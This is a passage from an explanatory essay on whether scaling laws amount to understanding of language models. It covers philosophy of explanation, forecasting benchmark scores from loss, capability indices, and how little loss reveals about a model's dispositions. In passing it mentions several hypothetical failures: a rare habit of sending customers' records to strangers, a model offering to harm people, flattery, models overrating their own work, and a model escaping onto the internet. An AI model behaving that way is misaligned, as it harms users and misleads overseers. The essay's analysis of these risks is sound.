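Ångström measured 6562.10, according to the table reproduced in *Balmer's formula*, so the formula was off by about three parts in a million. Balmer then tried m = 7, which gives 3969.65, at the edge of visible light. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, he knew only the first four lines at the time. A colleague then told him that astronomers had already seen the fifth line and several more that also fitted the formula.

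With one fitted constant, Balmer had matched four lines and correctly predicted others. But he did not know why hydrogen gives off these wavelengths, why the formula contains a 4, or where 3645.6 comes from. He died in 1898, as the Linda Hall Library notes, without learning the answers.

Bohr (1913) supplied it. He proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits, each with a fixed energy, and that the atom gives off light when the electron drops from one orbit to a lower one. The energy of orbit m is proportional to −1/m². The wavelength of the light from a drop to the second orbit is therefore given by

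1/λ = R × (1/2² − 1/m²)

Rearranging this gives Balmer's formula, with 4/R in place of 3645.6. Bohr calculated R, the Rydberg constant, from Planck's constant and the mass and charge of the electron. He later wrote, in *On the quantum theory of radiation and the structure of the atom*, that the result agreed closely with measurement. The 4 is there because all of Balmer's lines come from drops to orbit 2, and drops to other orbits produce other series of lines. Physicists soon gave up the orbits but kept the energy levels.

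If accurate prediction were enough for understanding, Balmer would have understood hydrogen better than anyone understands language models, because his error on the red line was hundreds of times smaller than the 0.2% error of Marin's best forecast. But a scaling law is better than Balmer's formula in one respect, which is that researchers can choose the values of its inputs, such as model size, and measure the result. Nobody in 1885 could set m to a chosen value and watch the light change, because the lines all appeared together and m only numbered them.

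### What would happen if someone changed something?

The philosopher James Woodward makes this difference the test of an explanation. In his account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a controlled change that has its effect only through the thing the experimenter means to change. A general relation explains an outcome if it correctly describes how the outcome would have differed had the causes been different.

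This deals with the flagpole example, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but extending the shadow with an umbrella doesn't change the pole's height. It also deals with the barometer example, because forcing the needle down doesn't bring a storm.

Woodward (1997) says that the relation must be invariant, meaning that it stays the same while other things change, but it needn't hold everywhere. He distinguishes invariance from being a law of nature. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, is invariant even though it fails when the spring is stretched too far. A relation that holds under a wider range of changes lets us answer more questions and so gives a deeper explanation.

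Scaling laws pass this test for loss. Developers choose a model's size and the amount of training text, and Hoffmann and colleagues varied both across hundreds of runs. Training Chinchilla tested what happens when a developer keeps the compute fixed and changes how it is split between the two, and the result went the way the formula predicts.

μP passes the test for the learning rate, since it predicts what will happen when a developer widens a network with or without rescaling the rate. Yang and colleagues tried both and got roughly the results that μP led them to expect.

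Woodward's definition of an intervention also helps explain what went wrong in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues did not adjust the warmup and optimiser settings to each run, so some of the change in loss came from poor training and not from the change in size or data. Their formula predicted the loss well for models trained in the same way. But it was wrong about how well a smaller model would do if trained properly on more text, which was what mattered to developers.

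A scaling law, like Hooke's law, holds only over a limited range. Each training recipe also has its own constants, just as each spring has its own stiffness, which someone has to measure. The central rule of μP is less tied to a recipe because it doesn't depend on the training text.

Woodward's account gives the best philosophical case for treating predictive control as understanding. Someone with a barometer can predict a storm but can't prevent it. A developer can predict which change in size, data or learning rate would lower the loss, and by how much, and then make that change. Simon and colleagues compare the study of hyperparameters to the use of the Reynolds number in engineering. An engineer can calculate this number from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, and use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. Working out the path of the turbulent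 fluid is extremely difficult, but it would be odd to say that an engineer who can't do it doesn't understand flow in pipes.

### What does the formula leave out?

Mechanist philosophers, including Carl Craver, hold that explaining how a system works requires describing its parts and how they act together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* says interpretability researchers are ultimately looking for this kind of explanation. Mechanists use the term "phenomenal model" for a formula that relates a system's inputs to its outputs but leaves out everything in between. The Chinchilla formula is a clear example.

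Critics, including Woodward, have taken the mechanists to mean that such formulas explain nothing. Siegel and Craver reply that this is a misreading. They accept Woodward's test, but insist on first asking what the formula is supposed to explain. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The gas law helps to explain why it popped, since it describes how heating affects the volume of a gas. But it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that expansion more exactly. The answer has to mention molecules. Siegel and Craver compare citing the law here to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to make people sleep.

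The same distinction applies to language models. The scaling law explains that Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. It doesn't explain why loss falls as a power of the amount of text, since it only states that pattern. The theories about dimensions, skills and correlations in text are attempts to explain it. The law also doesn't explain why Chinchilla gave a particular reply to a particular user.

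μP is harder to classify. For a model to be more than phenomenal, Craver and his fellow mechanist David Kaplan require only that it reveal some of the mechanism, and μP's calculation does, because it describes what happens to the weights inside a layer. But the calculation's central assumption holds only early in training, so μP may work partly for some other reason. A developer who only wants a good learning rate can ignore this, but someone who wants to know why the rate is good can't.

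Philosophers also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecules that open and close them. Craver considers the model only a sketch of a mechanism. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation by showing which details make no difference.

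If they are right, a scaling law's coarseness isn't a fault in itself. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a network's shape hardly affects its loss is informative, but it is only an observation. Physicists can do better in some cases. For example, magnets and fluids behave similarly near their critical points, and physicists can show mathematically why the differences between the materials don't matter there.

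### Understanding as a skill

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they find intelligible. One sign that they find a theory intelligible is that they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can tell at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside.

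By this standard, developers understand quite a lot about training. Someone who has grasped μP can see that a wider hidden layer needs a lower learning rate, and someone familiar with the Chinchilla formula can tell at a glance that Gopher was trained on too little text. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes engineers doing much the same when they use scaling laws to choose a model's size and data.

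De Regt's view also explains why some accurate predictions don't seem to involve understanding. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes neural networks that learned from past data to predict temperatures and other weather variables across the globe. A forecaster who only reads the network's output has a prediction, but may have no idea what a warmer ocean would lead to until they run the network again.

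But being able to use a theory well doesn't make it true. The 2020 scaling laws were just as easy to use, and companies that followed them built models that were too large.

### Which level is understood?

Someone who understands training may still understand little about the model it produces. Suppose a developer has a copy of the model and the user's prompt, and fixes the random choices among tokens. The developer can then predict exactly what the model will write by running the copy first. The text follows from known rules and starting conditions, so by Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, the calculation seems to be a complete explanation of everything the model writes. Hardly anyone would accept that, because the arithmetic, though complete, is at the wrong level of description.

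The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. Take a language model that adds two whole numbers:

- The computational level is what the system works out, which is the sum.
- The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, such as rotating positions on a circle.
- The implementation level is the physical process that carries this out, in this case electrical activity in computer chips.

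Researchers can understand a system at one of Marr's levels without understanding it at the others. For example, a model that rotates positions and a child who carries digits can get the same sums by different methods. Siegel and Craver note that Marr thought it best to begin at the computational level, because researchers who know precisely what a system does also know what a mechanism has to explain. A phenomenal model can be useful in the same way.

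In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the parts of AI that people understand are at the wrong level of abstraction. They use the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds in a corner. Someone who asks how it works wants to know about the gears, so an answer about quantum fields doesn't help. Similarly, someone could know everything about a model's weights, activations and training rule and still be perplexed when it did something unexpected.

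This is a good argument about the arithmetic and the training rule, but it needs adjusting for scaling laws, because the loss they predict is too coarse rather than too detailed. The loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so it is more like a car's fuel consumption than its atoms. Developers understand the fine details of a model and its average performance, but they know far less about what lies between, at the level of a car's gears.

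Simon and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour and that theories of small parts are too fine-grained to explain it. They reply that researchers can study deep learning as physics, biology or psychology, and will probably need all three. They count their theory of learning as physics, mechanistic interpretability as biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals as psychology. They concede that their theory is farther from psychology than interpretability is, and expect interpretability to connect the two.

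They also say these levels correspond roughly to Marr's. The match is loose because Marr's levels describe how a system works, whereas much of their theory is about how training produces the system. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* therefore treats the time span of an explanation as separate from its level.

In Siegel and Craver's example, evolution can explain why animals have organs that control the concentration of their blood, but someone has to study a kidney's filters and tubes to find out how it does this. Simon and colleagues hope their theory will be to interpretability what evolution is to biology. If it succeeds, it could explain why training tends to produce certain mechanisms, but researchers would still have to look inside a particular model to find out which ones it has.

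*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the success of scaling has reduced the need for explanations, because a method that scales well often keeps improving with more data and compute even if no one knows why.

### Is a law about loss interesting by itself?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the "scaling hypothesis" into two claims. The weak one is that loss falls as a power law as compute increases. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

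They regard the weak claim as easy to falsify, since it would be false if the loss stopped falling as developers kept adding compute. A single missed forecast is weaker evidence against it, because it may only show that the law for one recipe doesn't fit another. But they call the weak claim "empirically uninteresting" by itself. People care about the loss because they think a lower loss makes a model more capable, and without that connection it would hardly matter if the law failed.

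"Uninteresting" is too strong, since they also describe how useful the laws are to engineers. But they are right about why the laws attract so much attention and money, because people don't want a low loss for its own sake.

The usual argument for connecting prediction with understanding is the compression hypothesis. A model can't predict new text well by memorising old text, so it has to find compact patterns, and the best of these should describe the world that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that led to it. Some evidence supports this. Researchers found that a network trained on the board game Othello had an internal representation of the board, which affected the moves it chose. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that the general hypothesis still needs much better testing.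 In particular, a model could be simple in the theory's mathematical sense without simulating the world.

They argue that the strong claim can't be falsified as it stands. Part of the claim is that abilities appear unpredictably, so it doesn't specify which ones will appear or when. If an expected ability fails to appear, a supporter can always say that the next model will have it. This objection doesn't apply to a more exact claim, for example that a model with a given loss will solve a given share of a set of problems.

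Even an exact claim about ability needs a valid test, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that tests designed for people are valid for AI models. IQ tests are informative about people partly because someone who does well on one kind of task tends to do well on others. Commentators had credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 with 100, but the models' scores did not show the same pattern of correlations, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider these figures effectively meaningless. They don't conclude that the models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers. They recommend using a wider range of measures and preregistering predictions about abilities, as Marin later did for loss.

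## Does a predicted loss tell developers what a model will be able to do?

In late 2021 several AI researchers and forecasters argued online about whether GPT-3 should have surprised anyone. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, had plotted how well successive language models predicted the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-3's perplexity was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Barnett thought a competent observer in 2018 could have predicted something like it.

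Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had argued early on that larger models would keep improving, called this "a precise answer to the wrong question". In an interview he made up, a perplexity forecaster can only extend the trend line, and can't say at what perplexity a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, or which ability will appear next.

Branwen accepted that the trend had held, and thought GPT-3 was important partly for that reason. But he complained that nobody had known which abilities GPT-3 would have. A model's perplexity doesn't show that it will be useful at that level and a toy at a slightly higher one. He suspected that the smooth curve was the average of hundreds or thousands of separate jumps, much as Michaud and colleagues later proposed in their theory of skills.

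Yudkowsky agreed. Even if AI ended the world, he said, someone might be able to look back and find smooth trends underneath. Those trends would be useful to people who had watched AI develop on several other planets and so knew which abilities arrive at which point on the trend line, but nobody has done that.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought Branwen was attacking a straw man, since people usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about. He was happy to forecast benchmarks, or how much people would pay for AI's work, and said that anyone who thought these were the wrong measures should suggest others. Barnett pointed to a paper on a Google chatbot, in which perplexity had a nearly linear relationship with how sensible and specific people found the replies. He also found it suspicious that the abilities that supposedly improve suddenly are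 the ones that are hard to measure. But when Branwen asked who had predicted GPT-3's particular abilities, Barnett couldn't name anyone.

Christiano's claim that abilities follow trends of their own could be true even if Branwen is right that perplexity is little help in predicting them. Researchers have since tested both claims, mostly on benchmarks, which are easier to score than the milestones Yudkowsky had in mind.

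### From the loss to a test score

Multiple-choice tests ought to be the easiest case, because a model can take one by assigning probabilities to text, just as it does in training. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, worked out why forecasts go wrong even here. The usual scoring procedure has three steps:

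1. Find the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything that could come next.
2. Divide it by the total probability of all the listed answers, which gives the right answer's share.
3. Mark the question correct if no wrong answer has a larger share.

The loss concerns only the first step, and the other two steps also depend on the wrong answers. Suppose three models of increasing size answer the same four-choice question with these invented probabilities.

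| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Most likely wrong answer | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Other two wrong answers together | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the right answer, in nats | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Right answer's share | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Result | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

The loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 nats each time, but the medium model gets the question wrong because one wrong answer has gained more probability than the right one.

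Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. As compute increases, the probability of the wrong answers usually rises along with that of the right one. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The right answer's share had a correlation that high for only about 40% of questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

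Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these irregularities need not cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the mark only if one of them is about as probable as the right answer. To forecast the score well, a developer might have to forecast the probability of every wrong answer to every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can. Their argument shows only that the total score can be erratic, and experiments are needed to find out how often it is.

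### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers were arguing about the gap between loss and test scores well before this explanation. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities "emergent", and the strong scaling hypothesis is about these abilities.

Some of the suddenness comes from how answers are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and then 99%, and the digits are independent, its score rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%. Scoring each digit separately would have shown steady progress. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto point out that studies of emergence also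 often had very few models. A smooth but steep curve looks like a jump when only five models are spread over many orders of magnitude of compute.

This explains many of the jumps, but the score that jumps is still the one that matters to anyone who needs the correct sum. Scores on some tasks also jumped under gentler scoring. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores became predictable only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain threshold. If the losses of all a developer's models are still above that threshold, the developer has no trend to extrapolate.

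Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI forecast its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the share of problems solved. It also left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the overall trend was smooth.

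OpenAI gave a test called "hindsight neglect" as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. Each question describes a bet and its result, and asks whether the person was right to take it. Risking $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5, for example, is a bad decision even if the person happens to win. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, apparently because they judged the bets by their results. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, whereas anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted a worse score.

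### How often do scores follow the loss?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the results on each of the 46 tasks in a 2024 paper by Gadre and colleagues, which had argued that language models scale reliably. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, the score followed the loss closely enough to fit a simple formula. On the others, the score was too noisy, jumped, rose and then fell, got steadily worse as the loss improved, or had no visible trend.

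Even the choice of text for measuring the loss made a difference. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure the loss of all of them on the same text. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, both large collections made up mostly of web pages. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4, they found that at a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured the loss on computer code instead, the C4 models came out ahead, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

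The 39% figure depends on how the experiments were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in another study, which gave the models more answers to choose from. Gadre and colleagues did find a trend on a test of yes-or-no questions, where the other study found none because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks may have been too hard for the models tested. Lourie and colleagues say that their result describes current practice and that better techniques may make scores easier to predict.

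Much of the trouble seems to come from changes in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same pretraining loss, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues relied on this finding in their 2026 study of small models and checked it for two versions of the transformer that place the normalisation layers differently. On several easy tests, accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both versions.

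This is very useful to a developer choosing between two designs. If one reaches any given loss with less compute, it also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute, even if the developer doesn't know what those abilities are. But it doesn't answer Branwen. If two models trained on the same data both have a loss of 1.9 nats, testing one shows roughly what the other can do, but not what the first model to reach 1.8 will do.

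The finding also covers only pretrained models, and two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with quite different abilities after post-training.

### Forecasting the score without the loss

A developer can also do what Christiano suggested and extrapolate the scores themselves. Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on one fixed mix of web text, code and mathematics. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they found that accuracy, Q, depended on compute, C, in this way:

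−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants that differ from test to test. On multiple-choice tests, Q is the accuracy corrected for guessing, so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With four choices, a raw score of 55% becomes (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.40.

This is a power law, but accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute forms an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.6, for example, accuracy might go from 1% to 8%, 22%, 40%, 58%, 72% and 82%. Someone who saw only the scores might think there had been a breakthrough in the middle, although the same rule applies throughout.

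Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller models and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They also tried predicting the loss from compute and then the accuracy from the loss. In that comparison, the two-step method had an average error of over 4 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute the larger error to mistakes in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted accuracy.

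These forecasts are good but much less accurate than the best forecasts of loss. In the invented example above, 6.7 times more compute would raise a score of 40% to about 55%, so an error of 2 points would be about a seventh of the change. Marin's forecast of loss was off by roughly 1% of the predicted change, over a 300-fold increase in compute.

The formula also works only under limited conditions. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. When they trained another set of models on C4 alone, general knowledge scores again followed the formula, but code and mathematics scores stayed at chance. They did not test mixture-of-experts models or post-training. Their results therefore conflict less with those of Lourie and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Scores are fairly regular when models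 share a training recipe, the tests are popular and the models score clearly above chance, but there are many more exceptions across a wider range of tasks and training data.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, rather than using a formula, to predict how a model's scores would change during training. The network receives the model's scores from the first fifth of its training run and the probabilities the model gives to about 256,000 words of ordinary text. On 66 tasks, its predictions of later scores were off by an average of 2.0 points. The usual S-shaped formula for turning loss into accuracy was off by 3.6 points, even though it was given the true loss at each later stage. With that formula, most of the difficulty of predicting accuracy would remain even if developers could forecast the loss perfectly.

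About 90% of the network's advantage came from having the earlier scores and not being tied to one formula. The probabilities of individual words provided the rest. When Hu and colleagues replaced those probabilities with their average, which is close to what the loss measures, the network predicted no better than it did with the earlier scores alone. This may be because two models can have the same average while doing well on different words.

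The network also predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score on a task. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formula and 50% for chance. A company could save money by using these predictions to stop the worse run early. But the network can't help it decide whether to start a run, because it needs the first fifth of the results.

### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

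Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, without training any models themselves. The scores were correlated across benchmarks. A single number, roughly a weighted average of the eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. Within each family, that single number rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families needed much more compute than others to reach the same level.

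Ruan and colleagues then used the three numbers to predict harder tests, including four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. One was multiplying two-digit numbers. When they fitted a curve to the weaker models and extended it to the stronger ones, the typical error was about 35 points with compute as the predictor and about 10 with the three numbers. On AgentBench, which tests models on tasks that take many steps, the same method, fitted to weaker models, predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with a typical error of about 1.5 points.

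Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the emergent tasks were accurate. This is good evidence for Christiano's view that surprising abilities often follow from measurable ones.

It is weaker evidence that developers can predict a model's abilities before training it, because predicting GPT-4's score as an agent required its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which were available only after training. A developer could use compute to predict how the next model in a family will score on ordinary benchmarks, and then use those predictions to estimate its scores on harder tasks, but the errors would again compound.

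Companies release models only after post-training, so they mostly want to know how good a pretrained model can become. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores of several thousand post-trained models to estimate this, as the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

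They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, and did this three times. On four of the six benchmarks the limits barely changed, so a developer could have relied on the old figures. In mathematics they kept rising, because newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute. The benefit of post-training also varied. Pretrained models were close to the limit on a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining alone is therefore likely to be most misleading about the abilities that post-training improves most.

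### A steady index and uneven abilities

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which can be used to compare models over several years even though models soon reach the top of most individual tests. In September 2026 the group estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was 5 points above the previous record and somewhat ahead of the trend.

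Scores on individual tests have been much less steady. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that players have to explore to find out what to do. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a similar change in *The Epoch Brief* for the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

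At 14 points a year, the index would have risen by about 9 points between March and November. Scores on a test can jump during such a period if its tasks are all about equally hard, since a model that is good enough for one will soon be good enough for most. Jumps are more likely because people often design benchmarks around tasks that current models can't do, so scores on a new test tend to start near zero. Yudkowsky described something close to this in 2021, a smooth line with jumps on the surface. The index would have been a good guide to how much better models would be at the end of 2026, but not to which tests they would suddenly pass.

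The testing set-up can matter as much as the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard one. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the previous version, OpenAI reported 99.9%, also with an adapted set-up, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the result a step change for leading models. Forecasts of loss don't include the effect of software that people later build around a model.

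A single index also hides differences between fields. Epoch calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. This fits the results of Ruan and colleagues, in which one number left about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

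The gap between benchmarks and paid work is even wider. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a benchmark's freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by human evaluators. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

Epoch has tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to find the background information it needs and use various tools, and the graders hold it to the standard they expect of people. In October the team reported results for six models on 11 tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) added results for the two newest models. The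 table compares the four leading models' results on these tasks with their scores on the index.

| | Capabilities index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on the index but are 17 points apart on the work tasks. If the two rounds of grading are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about 5 points on the index without getting any better at Epoch's work, while Anthropic's gained 8 and got much better at it. There are only 11 tasks, so some of this may be luck. Full marks instead of none on two of them would produce a gap of 18 points. But a difference this large between models that score about the same on the index is a good reason not to use the index to forecast how useful a model will be in a particular job.

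None of the models in the November comparison met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Hong found that in research work they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and have trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Overrating their own work is as much a disposition as a lack of ability, and a benchmark with a fixed answer key probably wouldn't reveal it.

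## Does a model's loss say anything about what it wants or how it will behave?

Models with the same loss can behave differently. A critic of predictive control might go further and claim that loss and disposition are independent, so that learning a model's loss should not change how we expect it to behave. If so, developers could forecast a model's loss perfectly without learning anything about how it will behave once released.

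### A rare behaviour hardly moves an average

The loss is an average over every token in the test text, so a behaviour that affects few of them barely changes it. Suppose a model has a bad habit that shows at one token in a million, and its prediction there costs 5 nats more than a good model's. (This means that it gives the right token only about 1/150 of the probability it should.) The habit raises the loss by

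5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats

The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is about ten thousand times larger. Even Marin's best forecast was off by about 0.004 nats, and the habit would have to appear at one token in 1,250 to change the loss that much.

A habit this rare could still do a lot of harm. If the habit were sending customers' records to strangers, a service that generates a billion tokens a day would do it a thousand times a day. Developers also usually measure loss on text that people wrote, so the average doesn't include the model's own actions.

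This argument doesn't apply to every disposition. A model that flattered everyone constantly would predict ordinary human conversation noticeably worse. A developer who suspects a rare habit can measure the loss on text chosen to reveal it, where the full 5 nats would be obvious, but choosing that text requires already knowing what to look for.

### The formulas leave out the content

Neither the Chinchilla formula nor μP has a term for the values expressed in the training text. If a team replaced training stories in which kindness is rewarded with ones in which cruelty is rewarded, it would have to refit the Chinchilla constants, but it would use the same equations.

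In one artificial case, even the scaling law's constants would stay the same. Suppose a developer swaps the tokens for "help" and "harm" wherever they occur in the training and test text. A new network starts with random numbers for both tokens, drawn in the same way, so the swap can't make the text easier or harder to learn. The expected loss is identical at every size, although the new model offers to harm people where the old one offered to help. This shows that a scaling law depends on patterns among tokens, whatever the tokens refer to. It doesn't show that models with different values can have the same loss, because anyone who knew about the swap would find the same values expressed in different words.

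Some formulas do take account of the kind of text. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe "data mixing laws", which predict the loss on one type of text, such as computer code, from the mixture of sources in the training data:

loss = c + k·exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are each source's share of the training text. Researchers fit c, k and the t's to small models. A negative t means adding more of that source lowers the loss.

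Suppose one source of training data is sound medical advice and another is dangerous medical advice. The source that matches the test set would probably lower the loss more. The fitted numbers therefore measure how useful one text is for predicting another, and the developer still has to decide which text the model should resemble.

### How much does a low loss rule out?

Loss constrains a model's predictions only on the kind of text where someone measures it, and the constraint is loose even there. A result called Pinsker's inequality shows how loose. Take the excess loss, meaning the part above the floor. For any event, such as the next token being "yes" or "no", the inequality limits how far the model's probability can be from the true one:

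largest error ≤ √(excess loss / 2)

With the original constants, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25 nats. The limit is then √0.125, or about 0.35, so the model's probabilities could be wrong by up to 35 percentage points. With the constants from the 2024 refit, the excess loss is about 0.15 nats and the limit is about 27 points. When the excess loss is an average over many contexts, the limit applies to the average error.

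The inequality gives only an upper limit, but a model can come fairly close to it. Suppose that in some context people give an honest reply half the time and a flattering one half the time, and the first token shows which it will be. A model that gives the honest reply a probability of only 19% has an excess loss there of

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.19) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.81) ≈ 0.24 nats

The excess adds up over several tokens. Eight tokens at 0.25 nats each make 2 nats, and the limit is then 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. Sharper inequalities exist, but over a whole paragraph they also allow almost any difference.

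All of this concerns text like the test text. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use a tiny artificial language to show what can happen with other text. Every string in the language follows two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first, as in "aabb". The researchers gave a trained transformer prompts such as "abaa", which break the rule about order. The model could still obey the rule about equal numbers by adding two b's. But such prompts never occur in the language, so the loss is the same whatever the model does with them.

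With ordinary training, the model obeyed the matching rule in 43.7% of cases. Reizinger and colleagues also trained one model with extra data that encouraged it to follow the rule and another with data that discouraged it. All three reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

Real prompts may be very unlikely, but they are rarely impossible, so Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result for unlikely prompts. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in a prompt. Other researchers had proved that an ideal predictor has this ability on a simplified kind of text. Reizinger and colleagues showed that, on the same kind of text, another predictor can have a loss arbitrarily close to the ideal one's and still give the wrong answer after a long enough list of examples. This is possible because any particular long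 prompt is so improbable that a wrong answer after it adds almost nothing to the average loss.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would produce one. In the artificial language, an untrained network never followed the matching rule on the broken prompts, so the 43.7% was a result of training, but the loss can't explain it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. If those biases always favoured the same solution, the range of solutions that the loss allows would hardly matter in practice.

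### Same score, different behaviour

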